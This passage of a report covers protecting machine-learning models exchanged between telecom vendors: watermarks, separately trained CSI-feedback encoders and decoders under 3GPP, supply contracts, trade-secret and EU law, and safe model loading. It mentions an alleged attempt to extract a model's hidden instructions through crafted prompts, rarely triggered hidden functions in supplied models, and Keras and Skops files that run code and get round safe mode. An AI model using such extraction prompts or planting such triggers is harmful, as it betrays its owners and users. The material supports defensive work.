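The owner can also plant the mark in the copy rather than in the original model. In a scheme called DAWN, the service gives false answers to a few queries, and a substitute model trained on the service's answers learns the false ones too. Atli and colleagues consider the scheme effective but point out that false answers may be unacceptable in uses such as malware detection. A detector of abnormal phones is a similar product, so the same objection may apply.

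Vendor A could perhaps raise the load predictor's output by 0.2 points for a secretly chosen half of all area and hour combinations. The operator would hardly notice, and a substitute trained on hundreds of thousands of predictions might pick up the pattern. Vendor B could weaken the pattern by also training on the loads it later observed. None of these evaluations used a forecasting model, so it's hard to say how well this would work.

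### Getting someone else to believe the test

Vendor A must be able to query the suspect model to run any of these tests. If vendor B's new predictor runs only inside operators' networks, vendor A needs an operator's help. A product that rejects impossible inputs will also reject many watermark inputs, whether or not its model is a copy.

It is unclear whether any court has accepted a watermark, a fingerprint or dataset inference as proof of copying, or whether any standards body has approved a test. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, argue that ownership claims must be impossible to forge or deny, and that disputes over them need a trusted arbitrator, such as a legal agency. An arbitrator could hold the deposited hash, run the secret inputs itself, and measure the rate of chance matches on unrelated models that vendor A had no part in choosing. Vendors A and B could agree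 on an arbitrator before A hands over the model, when neither yet knows which of them will accuse the other.

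## Making two vendors' models work together without exchanging them

Hiding a model is harder when another vendor has to build something that works with it, as with the halves of a two-sided model. The most developed example is in the radio link between a phone and a base station, where the phone vendor's model compresses a measurement of the link and the network vendor's model reconstructs the measurement.

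In *beamforming*, a base station with several antennas aims a signal at a phone by adjusting the strength and timing of each antenna's signal so that the waves reinforce one another where the phone is. The right adjustments depend on how walls, vehicles and the phone's position affect the signal. Many networks send and receive on different frequencies, so the base station can't work out the adjustments from the signals it receives. Instead, the phone measures a known test signal, calculates the adjustments and reports them. These reports, called *channel state information (CSI) feedback*, use up radio capacity, and the base station needs new ones many times a second.

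### One model compresses, the other restores

Phones already shorten their reports with standard tables, or *codebooks*. A neural network can shorten them further by learning which patterns are common. The phone runs one half of the network, the *encoder*, which turns a report into a short code, and the base station runs the other half, the *decoder*, which turns the code back into a report.

Suppose a report contains two numbers, usually in the ratio 3 to 4 in this area. The encoder multiplies the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 and sends only the sum. For (3, 4), it sends 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The decoder multiplies 5 by 0.6 and by 0.8 and gets (3, 4) back. If the report is (3.5, 4), the encoder sends 5.3 and the decoder returns (3.18, 4.24), which is close but not exact.

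A decoder trained on data where the usual ratio is 4 to 3 would turn the same 5 into (4, 3). Real codes contain dozens of numbers with no agreed meaning, so an encoder and decoder that haven't been trained to match will usually produce nonsense.

The simplest way to match two vendors' models is to train them as one model, adjusting both sets of weights together. This tends to give the best match, but it exposes both models to whoever runs the training.

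### Training the halves separately

Korpi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning*, describe a way to avoid this. Qualcomm acted as the phone vendor and Nokia as the network vendor:

1. Qualcomm trained an encoder together with a stand-in decoder, which it used only for training.
2. Qualcomm ran a large set of channel reports, in the hundreds of thousands, through the finished encoder and recorded each report with its code.
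3. Qualcomm gave Nokia these pairs, along with the table for turning the transmitted bits back into numbers.
4. Nokia trained its own decoder to turn each code back into the report it came from.

Nokia never saw Qualcomm's encoder or stand-in decoder, and Qualcomm never saw Nokia's decoder. In the two-number example, Nokia would receive the original numbers with their codes, such as (3, 4) with 5 and (6, 8) with 10. It could then work out that multiplying each code by 0.6 and 0.8 recovers the two numbers.

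The real reports were much larger. The base station had eight antennas, and the encoder processed the radio band in blocks of 14 slices. Each combination of antenna and slice needs two 16-bit numbers, so one block takes 8 × 14 × 2 × 16 = 3,584 bits. A full report covered 70 slices, or five blocks, for each of four parallel data streams. That makes 20 blocks, or 71,680 bits.

The encoder turned each block into 64 numbers and rounded each to one of four levels, so each number took 2 bits. The phone sent 20 blocks of 128 bits, or 2,560 bits, a 28-fold reduction. At one report every 10 milliseconds, this cuts the traffic from about 7.2 megabits a second to 0.26.

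A network vendor has to support phones from many companies. It could train a separate decoder for each phone vendor's encoder, but the base station would have to store all the decoders and switch between them quickly. Korpi and colleagues instead trained a single decoder on the combined datasets, with one number added to each code to identify the encoder that produced it.

The method also works in reverse. The network vendor can train its decoder first, with a stand-in encoder, and send pairs that the phone vendor uses to train the real encoder. The phone vendor can later retrain its encoder, and the network vendor may not have to retrain its decoder.

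### How well the separate halves worked

The researchers measured accuracy by how closely the restored beam pointed in the same direction as the original. For an original x and a restored version y, the score is

(x · y)² / (|x|² |y|²),

where x · y multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. (With the complex numbers used in radio, the calculation is slightly different.) A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. The restored (3.18, 4.24) scores 0.994 against (3.5, 4). A report of (10, 5), which is far from the usual ratio, would come back as (6, 8) and score only 0.8.

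Qualcomm supplied two encoders, a convolutional network and a transformer. The table compares Qualcomm's own stand-in decoders with the decoders Nokia trained separately. Stream 1 is the strongest of the four data streams.

| | Convolutional: Qualcomm's decoder | Convolutional: Nokia's dedicated decoder | Convolutional: Nokia's common decoder | Transformer: Qualcomm's decoder | Transformer: Nokia's dedicated decoder | Transformer: Nokia's common decoder |
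|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream 1 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Stream 2 | 0.872 | 0.883 | 0.871 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| Stream 3 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.748 | 0.781 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| Stream 4 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.665 | 0.668 |
| Average, as published | 0.815 | 0.814 | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.816 |

(The published transformer averages are up to 0.01 lower than the means of the four rows.)

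By either calculation, separate training reduced performance by less than 0.01 on average. The common decoder did almost as well as the dedicated ones, but both encoders came from Qualcomm, and encoders from competing phone vendors might differ more. Korpi and colleagues say researchers still need to test a wider range of architectures.

They also tested the system over the air at Nokia's campus in New Jersey, with the phone in a vehicle and the antennas in a fifth-floor window. The next table gives the increase in download speed over conventional feedback, using the transformer encoder:

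| Training data | Average of seven places in line of sight | Average of three places out of sight | Lowest and highest | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor channels | 66.9% | 65.6% | 39.1% to 96.1% | 66.5% |
| Outdoor channels | 59.3% | 67.6% | 30.4% to 100.4% | 61.8% |
| Both | 69.4% | 63.0% | 28.4% to 96.4% | 67.5% |

The models trained indoors did better in these tests than those trained outdoors. The researchers think the outdoor training data contained too little noise to prepare a model for weaker signals. On a consumer graphics card, Nokia's decoder took about 0.32 milliseconds to restore a full report, which was fast enough for the prototype.

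The size of the speed gains is harder to interpret because the conventional system, a codebook called Type I, used one set of adjustments for the whole band, while the neural network used different ones for each slice. Korpi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the gains, though they don't think it was a major factor. A more detailed codebook, enhanced Type II, also adjusts each slice separately and would have been a tougher comparison. The trial shows that separately trained halves can work together over a real radio link, but not how much they improve on the best existing codebook.

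### Three options for a standard

3GPP studied two-sided models in Releases 18 and 19 and published the results in report TR 38.843. It then began work on a standard for Release 20. 3GPP's *Moderator’s summary for AI 9.3.1.3 AIML for NR air interface Phase 2* (2025) defines three ways for vendors to match their halves of a model.

With a *fully specified reference model*, which 3GPP calls Direction C, the standard contains a complete model, including its weights. This model can cover the encoder, the decoder or both. Each vendor can then train its own half to work with the published model, without contacting the other vendor.

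Qualcomm and the test-equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz trained their halves of a model separately and used specified reference models to make them compatible, according to the trade publication Pipeline. Rohde & Schwarz's *ML-based CSI-RS feedback enhancements* reports a 51% increase in download speed over standard 5G, though the decoder ran in a network emulator instead of a base station.

With a *standard encoder structure and exchanged parameters* (option 3a-1), 3GPP specifies only the architecture of a reference encoder. The network vendor trains an encoder with that architecture and sends the weights to the phone vendor, which uses them to develop its own encoder.

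With a *standard dataset format* (option 4-1), one vendor sends the other pairs of reports and codes, as with Nokia and Qualcomm. However, the network vendor sends the pairs to the phone vendor, so they describe the network vendor's reference encoder, not the one in the phone.

| Option | What the network vendor discloses | Phone vendor's freedom of design | Likely loss compared with joint training | Amount of data exchanged |
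|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified reference model | Nothing about its own model | High, if its encoder works with the published decoder | Depends on how well a general model suits local conditions | None |
| Standard structure, exchanged parameters | All the weights of its reference encoder | Moderate, because the supplied encoder has a fixed architecture | Little, if the phone can run the supplied encoder unchanged | About 2 MB for 500,000 parameters at four bytes each |
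| Standard dataset | The behaviour of its reference encoder, and the channel data | High | 0% to 5.1% in 3GPP's study | About 225 MB |

The 225 MB figure comes from 3GPP's radio group. The parameter figure assumes an encoder at the upper limit 3GPP is aiming for, but could be smaller because 3GPP plans to specify only rounded parameters.

The loss figures for the dataset option come from TR 38.843, as quoted in 3GPP's *FL summary # 1 for inter-vendor training collaboration* (2025). In these tests, the network vendor trained first and shared its data with one phone vendor. When the dataset contained unrounded codes, two companies found losses of at most 0.1% and another found 2.03%. With rounded codes, three companies found losses of up to 1.02% and three found between 1.46% and 5.1%. Losses were generally higher when the two vendors used different types of architecture.

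### What companies disagreed about in October 2025

That last result helps explain the main argument over confidentiality. A phone vendor gets a better match if it knows how the network vendor designed its reference encoder, but the network vendor may consider the design a trade secret.

According to 3GPP's summary of the October proposals, Apple, Qualcomm and six other companies wanted the network vendor to disclose how its reference encoder divides a report into pieces, for example by antenna or by frequency. Apple and MediaTek also asked for the type of architecture. ZTE objected to sharing these details, while Huawei, Ericsson and Panasonic opposed sharing model structure or design information more generally. The split mostly follows the two sides of the radio link, with exceptions such as Nokia, a network vendor that supported disclosing how the encoder adapts to reports of different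 sizes.

Apple's delegate, who was moderating the discussion, proposed three options. The network vendor could send the design details as long as they revealed nothing proprietary, the phone vendor could assume that the design matched 3GPP's standard test encoder, or 3GPP could write the details into the specification. The last two would avoid disclosing a company's own choices but would discourage network vendors from using a better design.

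Companies also disagreed about whether to exchange codes before or after rounding. Fifteen, including Nokia, Qualcomm and Huawei, preferred unrounded codes because they allow a better match. Twelve, including Ericsson, Samsung and Google, preferred rounded codes, mainly because they take less space. If each unrounded number took 32 bits, the 64-number code in the Nokia and Qualcomm trial would take 2,048 bits unrounded and 128 bits rounded.

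Lenovo raised a different concern, that the exchange could reveal which company made the equipment at the other end. It proposed sending datasets and parameters through a function in the operator's core network, so the vendors would not have to identify themselves to each other.

### What 3GPP has decided since

In November 2025, the radio group agreed on much of the dataset's layout. 3GPP's *Session Notes of AI 10.1* (2025) records that each set of channel reports will come with matching sets of codes in different sizes. A *pairing ID* will link the dataset to the models that can work together. The network vendor can supply its own table of rounding levels, or the phone vendor can use a standard one.

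Before the December plenary, the group responsible for performance requirements had reported that a reference model was feasible, but companies still disagreed about which options to standardise. Huawei supported the dataset, NTT DOCOMO supported parameter exchange, ZTE wanted parameter exchange and the reference model, and CATT wanted all three.

The plenary decided to continue with all three. NEC's *Discussion on management support for Two-sided AI/ML Model training* (2026) reports that the plenary also ruled out sending datasets or parameters over the radio link, so they will travel between servers. This makes dataset size much less of a problem.

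The decision applies to Release 20 and does not commit 3GPP to supporting all three options in 6G. 3GPP's *Draft Agenda* (2026) includes a working principle that 6G standards should avoid several options for the same function. The research company Ofinno, reporting on the November meetings, describes growing frustration with optional features that companies rarely deploy. Approving everything settled the immediate disagreement, but some of this work may well be left out of 6G.

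In February 2026, the radio group chose a format for the channel reports in the dataset. It also agreed that a pairing ID can refer to the fully specified reference model, according to 3GPP's *Session Notes of AI 9.1* (2026). A phone and a base station could then use models made to match the standard, even if their vendors had never exchanged anything.

3GPP still had to choose the route between the vendors' servers. In Ericsson's *Pseudo-CR TR 28.882 Add solution to two-sided ML model training use case* (2026), the phone vendor's training server requests data from the operator's management system, which checks that the server has permission, collects the data from suitable base stations and delivers it. The operator would control access, as it does when vendors share whole models in the core network, but Ericsson left the access rights to be defined later.

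Ericsson also wanted the request to name the network vendors the phone vendor had already tested its model with, because the halves would not work together without such tests. So even with a standard dataset, the two companies may need to cooperate directly before their products can work together.

In May 2026, 3GPP was still deciding how large the reference model should be. 3GPP's *Ad-hoc minutes for [119][214] NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026) gives a target for the encoder of at most 500,000 parameters and 8 million calculations per run, so that it can run on a phone. The working design was a transformer with four main blocks. Qualcomm and MediaTek found that three blocks worked almost as well. OPPO wanted two, but Ericsson reported poor results with that number. The group was also considering a larger decoder, but Rohde & Schwarz wanted one small enough to run on existing test equipment.

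The 5G specifications in Release 20 are due to freeze in March 2027, and the final interface details are due in June (Jain and Chen, 2026, *3GPP Release 20*).

### What the shared pairs give away

Korpi and colleagues present their method as confidential, and it keeps the architecture and weights from the other vendor. But they also call the shared dataset an "implicit description" of the encoder. They did not measure how well someone could use it to imitate the encoder, so the extent of that risk can only be inferred.

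Nokia used pairs of codes and reports to train its decoder to turn codes into reports. It could have used the same pairs to train an encoder to do the reverse. In the two-number example, the codes for (3, 4) and (3.5, 4) are enough to work out both of the encoder's weights. A real encoder is too complex to solve this way, but a network vendor could train an imitation of it. This would be much like the unauthorised distillation of language models, except that the encoder's owner would have supplied the outputs itself.

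The conditions are fairly good for someone trying to copy the model. A phone vendor using the Nokia and Qualcomm method hands over hundreds of thousands of realistic examples, compared with at most 45,000 in the image experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues. The vendor also supplies the original reports, which the base station does not receive with the codes in normal operation.

However, the recipient can't choose the inputs, which rules out most methods for recovering exact weights. Rounding also makes the weights harder to work out, as it does with the load predictor. The companies that wanted rounded codes mainly wanted to save space, but rounding would probably also reveal less about the encoder.

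3GPP's dataset option relies on imitation. In one of the two training methods 3GPP considers feasible, the phone vendor trains its encoder directly on the network vendor's pairs. Many companies also wanted a performance target based on how closely the new encoder's codes match the original ones. The small losses in TR 38.843 suggest that shared data can be enough to build an encoder that works nearly as well as a jointly trained one. They do not show how faithfully it would reproduce the original's mistakes, which would matter more to an attacker.

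The harm depends on which model the pairs describe. In 3GPP's version, they describe a reference encoder that the network vendor made for training, so copying it may do little damage. But in 3GPP's other training method, the phone vendor first uses the pairs to train its own decoder. That decoder could imitate a real product, the decoder in the network vendor's base stations.

In the Nokia and Qualcomm version, the pairs describe the encoder that runs in the phone. A network vendor that doesn't make phones may have little use for a copy of that encoder, but Samsung and Huawei sell both phones and network equipment. The recipient could also pass the dataset to one of the phone vendor's competitors. That competitor would still have to make its copy small and efficient enough for a phone, because the pairs don't show how the phone vendor did that.

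The channel reports can be sensitive too, because they contain some information about the phone's surroundings. Korpi and colleagues avoided using customers' data by taking measurements with their own test equipment. They also suggest using synthetic data. Synthetic reports would protect users' privacy, but the codes attached to them would still reveal information about the encoder.

A vendor that doesn't want to disclose even this much could train its half against 3GPP's fully specified reference model. It would not have to send the other vendor anything, but the two halves might match less accurately than if it had trained for a particular partner's model.

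## Contracts, trade-secret law and the integrator's need to inspect

Vendor B can misuse vendor A's load predictor without breaking any technical protection, either by studying the decrypted weights or by training a substitute on the predictions. A contract can forbid both. It can also settle matters that 3GPP leaves to the parties' "trust model", such as encryption in the operator's repository.

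However, B is also the *integrator*, the company that builds the model into a working product. It has to know that the model is accurate and that the file won't damage its systems, and the easiest way to check is to look inside the file. A contract that protected only A's secrets would leave B selling a product it couldn't fully check.

### What a supply contract can control

A contract for the load predictor might contain the clauses below. Most breaches would happen inside B's offices, where A can't see them.

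| Clause | What it might require | What a breach could look like | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | B runs the model in one product, for one operator | B uses it in a trial for a second operator | The second operator; A, if the model has to check in with A's servers |
| Reverse engineering | B does not analyse the file or try to recover its contents | An engineer opens the decrypted file to see which inputs matter most | Almost nobody outside B |
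| Training on outputs | B does not train other models on the predictions | B adds six months of saved predictions to its own training data | B's staff; perhaps A, if a watermark survives in the copy |
| Staff and subcontractors | Only people on an agreed list can open the file | B sends the file to a contractor that also works for vendor C | An auditor who compares the access log with the list |
| Logging and audit | B records who opened the file and how many predictions it made | B's log shows 24,000 predictions on a day when the model made 60,000 | The operator, or A's own program if it keeps a count |
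| Deletion | B deletes every copy when the contract ends | A copy stays in a backup | An auditor, if B discloses where its backups are |
| Liability | B pays for the harm if it leaks or copies the model | B leaks the file and refuses to pay | A, which then has to prove its loss |

The clause on outputs needs the most careful wording. B has to save some predictions to check them against the loads that followed, so a ban on storing them would not work. A could let B keep them for 90 days to monitor accuracy, but forbid B from using them as training data or giving them to anyone else. The deletion clause should cover any substitute trained on the predictions as well as the original file.

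B is unlikely to let a competitor's engineers search its computers, so an audit clause usually needs an outside auditor. The clause should also specify what triggers an audit. For example, A could demand one if the operator's count of predictions differed from B's by more than 5%.

Contracts often cap each side's liability. Suppose B pays €200,000 a year for the load predictor, and the contract caps liability at one year's fees. If developing its own predictor would cost €2 million, B could copy A's model, pay the full €200,000 in damages and still save €1.8 million. The parties can exempt breaches of confidentiality from the cap, but A must then prove how much it lost. They can instead agree on a fixed payment in advance. If B thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, however, the payment would have to exceed €20 million for B to expect a loss from copying, and a court might refuse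 to enforce a sum so far above the likely harm.

### Terms that model owners already publish

Several large AI companies publish terms that restrict reverse engineering and the training of competing models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to develop competing models with its outputs. They also forbid attempts to discover the underlying components of its services, except where the law overrides that ban. Anthropic's commercial terms contain similar bans.

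Both companies wrote these terms for models that stay on a provider's servers. Meta distributes the weights of its Llama models, and its Llama 2 licence forbade using Llama's outputs to improve another large language model. The Llama 3.1 licence let developers train other models on the outputs, but if they distributed such a model, its name had to begin with "Llama".

Google's terms for Gemma 3 are probably the most useful example for vendor A. They define derivatives of Gemma to include models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like it, so the original restrictions also apply to those models. With a similar definition, A would not have to show that B had copied any weights.

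A ban on "competing" models would work poorly between A and B, because B may have sold its own load predictor for years and could hardly promise to stop improving it. The contract should instead forbid a specific act, such as training on A's predictions, and leave B free to train on the network's actual loads.

### Trade secrets and reasonable measures

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. If B gives the load predictor to C, A has no contract with C to enforce, but trade-secret law may still help.

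The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) allows almost any kind of technical or business information to be a trade secret, including formulas, methods and programs. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The EU definition is similar. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, says the information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret.

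A model's weights, feature list and training recipe could all qualify as trade secrets. What counts as a reasonable effort to keep them secret depends on the circumstances, but the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2016) notes that it would ordinarily include limiting access and telling employees that the information is confidential. For the load predictor, A could point to its encryption, its list of permitted vendors and its contract with B. If A had left the file unencrypted in a repository that C built, C could argue that A had not made a reasonable effort.

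Very simple models may not qualify as trade secrets. Three ordinary queries were enough to recover the weights of the two-feature congestion model described earlier. A competitor could argue that those weights were never a trade secret because anyone with access could readily discover them. That argument would be much weaker for a neural network that takes millions of queries to recover.

Under the US definition, C would be liable for using the load predictor if it knew, or had reason to know, that the model came from someone who had a duty to keep it secret. A should therefore notify C in writing as soon as it suspects a leak, because C could not plausibly claim ignorance after that.

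### When reverse engineering is lawful

Trade-secret law does not give an owner exclusive rights to an idea. B may develop the same model independently, and in some circumstances it may take A's product apart to see how it works.

In the EU, Article 3 of Directive (EU) 2016/943 allows a person to learn a trade secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. A person who relies on possession, as B would, must also be free from any "legally valid duty" to limit what they learn.

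US law reaches a similar result through its definition of "improper means", which the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added to the United States Code. The definition includes theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but expressly excludes reverse engineering.

| What B does | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Studies the file, with no contractual limit or duty of secrecy | Lawful | Not improper means |
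| Studies the file despite a valid ban | Outside the exception for reverse engineering, and a breach of contract | A breach of contract; also a trade-secret claim if B broke a duty to keep the secret or limit its use |
| Trains its own model on the network's loads | Lawful | Lawful |
| Gets the file by posing as another vendor | Probably unlawful | Improper means |

Without a contractual ban, B could open the file, learn which features A uses and put them in its own product, and A would have little legal recourse. In the US, a ban on reverse engineering alone may not be enough for a trade-secret claim, because the definition of improper means still excludes reverse engineering. But misappropriation also includes using a secret acquired under a duty to limit its use. The contract should therefore ban reverse engineering, identify the weights and features as confidential, and restrict what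 B may do with them.

### What EU software law allows B to do anyway

A contractual ban blocks the EU exception only if it is legally valid, and EU software law invalidates some bans. Under Article 5(3) of the Software Directive (2009/24/EC), someone with the right to use a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it normally. Article 6 lets them decompile it (turn the compiled program back into readable code) when this is indispensable for making another program work with it. Article 8 voids any contract term that takes these rights away.

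The right to decompile is narrow. B could use it to find out what input format A's application requires, but only if A had not already made that information readily available. B could not use what it learned for other purposes, or to write a program substantially similar in its expression. A can remove most of B's grounds for decompiling by giving B good interface documentation.

It's less clear whether these rights extend to a model's weights. The directive covers computer programs without defining them. The software that runs the load predictor is plainly a program, but the predictor's weights, 0.7 and 0.3, are numbers that the program uses. In *Sony v Datel* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive did not protect the values of variables that a game stored in memory while it ran, as long as those values didn't make it possible to reproduce the program. That suggests weights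 may also fall outside the directive. The comparison isn't exact, because a game's variables keep changing while a model's weights are a fixed part of the product.

If the weights were excluded, A could not use software copyright to protect them, but Article 8 would not override A's ban on analysing them.

The right to observe a running program also makes it unclear how far a contract can restrict the use of a model's outputs. B could argue that it is studying A's model whenever it compares inputs with predictions. A court might accept that and still enforce a ban on using the predictions to train a competing product, because such training goes well beyond studying how the program works. No EU court appears to have decided the question. In the US, by contrast, a federal appeals court in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) upheld a software licence's ban on reverse engineering.

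### Copyright in weights, and recent cases

Copyright is a doubtful basis for protecting weights because it generally requires a person's creative choices, and a training program sets the weights automatically. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, but a court may not treat the resulting numbers as their creative work. The EU's separate database right protects investment in collecting existing data rather than creating new data, so it may not cover weights either.

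The best-known recent rulings on model weights concern whether they contain copies of other people's works. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store the photographs. Neither court had to decide whether the developer owned copyright in the weights.

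A Chinese case is much closer to vendor A's position. Douyin, which runs the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had a model that turned pictures of people into cartoons. In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that a competing photo app had used that model's architecture and parameters, and ruled for Douyin under unfair-competition law. In China, at least, an owner may therefore be able to stop a competitor from using a copied model even if copyright does not protect it.

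Cases about outputs depend heavily on how the copier got them. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway used someone else's medical registration number to open an account, then entered prompts designed to expose the model's hidden instructions. If the allegation is true, the false identity could count as misrepresentation under the US definition, but OpenEvidence would still have to show that the instructions were a trade secret.

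In *Compulife v. Newman* (2024), a US appeals court upheld a finding of trade-secret misappropriation against competitors who had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The database behind the quotes was secret, even though anyone could see a single quote. A could make a similar argument if B sent A's model huge numbers of artificial queries. A's case would be weaker if B only saved the predictions it received in normal use, so a clear contractual ban matters more in that situation.

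Copyright protects A's predictions even less. In February 2025, a Delaware court held that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using summaries of legal points written by Thomson Reuters' editors to train a competing search tool. Ross appealed. Unlike those summaries, a prediction of 66% contains no text that copyright could protect.

### What the integrator has to find out

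B can test the load predictor's accuracy on past data without seeing inside it. Finding the cause of a bad prediction is harder.

Suppose the model predicts a load of 20% near a stadium, but a match drives the load to 90%. The operator may have supplied a wrong measurement, B's software may have computed a feature over the wrong time window, or A may never have trained the model on data from match days. B should record the raw measurements, the features computed from them, the model's version and its output. A can then run the same features through its own copy of the model. If that copy also predicts 20%, B's software ran the model correctly, and the measurements and features should be checked next. B doesn't need the weights for this, but A needs some of the operator's data, so the contract should also cover A's access to that data.

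Hidden functions are the hardest to test for. Suppose one input in 10,000 triggers a deliberately wrong answer. If B tests 1,000 random inputs, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 = 9.5%.

With 30,000 inputs, the chance rises to 95%. But someone who planted a hidden function could make the trigger much rarer. If only one input in a billion set it off, the operator's 24,000 predictions a day would have less than a 1% chance of revealing it in a year.

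Inspecting the weights may help, but a neural network's weights are hard to interpret. B may get more protection from limiting what the model can do. For example, the operator could reject a prediction that jumps from 30% to 100% in one step, or require confirmation from a second source before shutting down part of its network.

### Loading a supplied model safely

Opening a model file can also compromise the computer. Many formats store both the model's weights and instructions for rebuilding the model, and a malicious supplier, or someone who tampered with the file, can add harmful instructions. These may run as soon as B loads the file, before the model makes any predictions.

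In *When Secure Isn't*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined tools advertised as making models safer to load. They found six previously unknown flaws in Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and Skops, a tool for saving models made with the scikit-learn library. Each flaw let an attacker run any code on the victim's computer.

Both tools describe a model in JSON, a text format that contains data rather than code, but the software calls the functions listed in the description. In one attack, the researchers described a system command as if it were one of the model's layers, and Keras ran it. Keras's developers then restricted which modules a file could use. The researchers got around this by using Keras's own functions to turn off its "safe mode" and then load a second, malicious model.

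They also uploaded the six attacks to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, with the site's permission. This was several weeks after the flaws had become public. The site combines the results of several scanners into one label:

| Attack | Label |
|---|---|
| Keras: a system command disguised as a layer | Unsafe |
| Keras: its own functions used to turn off safe mode | None, because one scanner never finished |
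| Keras: an older file format for which safe mode did nothing | Unsafe |
| Skops: a harmless object used to reach dangerous functions | Safe |
| Skops: a misleading name that hid the function being called | Safe |
| Skops: a file that made it switch to a less secure loader | Unsafe |

None of the scanners supported the Skops format, yet the site labelled two working attacks "Safe". It also labelled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe". Developers have fixed all six flaws, but Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

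Labels such as "safe" also affect how careful people are. Among 53 survey respondents who had loaded or shared models, 83% worried about malicious code when Keras's safe mode was off, compared with 15% when it was on. The sample was small and not representative, but such a large drop suggests that many users trust the setting too much.

B can reduce the risk by accepting only restricted formats. ONNX limits a model to a fixed set of mathematical operations, which makes hidden code unlikely. A weights-only file is also safer, but B then has to get the architecture code separately and trust that instead. Both choices require A to deliver the model in a form that is easy to read once decrypted.

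A's protections can make B's checks harder. A scanner can't examine an encrypted file, and if the model decrypts only inside a trusted execution environment, B can't scan it there either. B can still run that environment without internet access, limit its memory and processor time, and let it exchange only load readings and predictions. If the model has to contact A's key server at start-up, B can allow that one connection. Digregorio and colleagues also recommend isolating shared models and checking the file's hash against a trusted value to make sure nobody has altered it.

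### What the EU AI Act requires

For some products, the law obliges A to help B. Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers companies that supply parts of *high-risk* AI systems, the category with the strictest safety requirements short of a ban. The Act calls the company responsible for the complete system its *provider*.

EU legislators amended Article 25 in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the current text. Paragraph 4 requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment added AI models to the supplies covered. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model.

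The load predictor probably isn't high-risk, because the European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 list predicting network load among the uses with no direct safety function. The Act's recitals also exclude components used only for cybersecurity, and A's detector of abnormal phone behaviour may well be one. But the draft classifies systems that control fire alarms in data centres as high-risk, so if A supplied a model for such a system, B would need the written agreement.

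The operator could also change the purpose of A's packaged application by making it part of a high-risk system. The operator would then become the provider under the Act, and A would have to supply documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Paragraph 2 exempts A if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so A has good reason to put that in the contract.

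Paragraph 4 has no such exemption. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) argues that suppliers should still be able to exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and accepted it. He also proposes that the duty apply only to suppliers with a direct contract with the provider. Both proposals would reduce suppliers' obligations, and neither is settled law. The series they appear in received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which supply AI products themselves.

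The Act's protection of trade secrets is also incomplete. Paragraph 5 protects trade secrets and other confidential information under paragraphs 2 and 3, but does not mention paragraph 4. The Commission's summary of the article, which isn't legally binding, suggests that the protection applies throughout. Recital 88 covers suppliers under paragraph 4, and Schnurr reads it as protecting source code and model weights, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and don't create obligations of their own.

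A can also rely on the limits of the duty, which covers only the help the provider needs to comply. B could link a request for A's accuracy results at different temperatures to the Act's accuracy requirements, but it would find it much harder to justify asking for the full training recipe. Schnurr suggests that B should be entitled to more information the more the model affects the whole system's risks.

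These duties don't apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, including safety components of critical digital infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, also lists a 2030 deadline for systems that public authorities use. In the regulation, that date is part of the rule for systems already on the market, so a supplier should not assume that it covers new products.

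The July amendments also made breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 punishable by fines. The Act caps these fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The Commission planned to issue guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). Until it does, companies have to decide for themselves how much information an agreement must cover.

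### ETSI's baseline for AI security

A and B could base part of their contract on EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline security standard for AI. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and it includes measures that protect each side.

For the owner, the standard calls for limits on how fast customers can query a model, partly to hinder reverse engineering. It also asks developers to check that a model's outputs don't let users work out its non-public parts. For the integrator, it requires developers to test a model's security before release and publish hashes so that recipients can check the files. It also recommends sharing test findings with the companies that run the model and using independent security testers.

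The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It also leaves the details to the companies, so a contract that required only "compliance with EN 304 223" would not settle how many queries B may send or which test results A must disclose.

### Ways to inspect a model without handing it over

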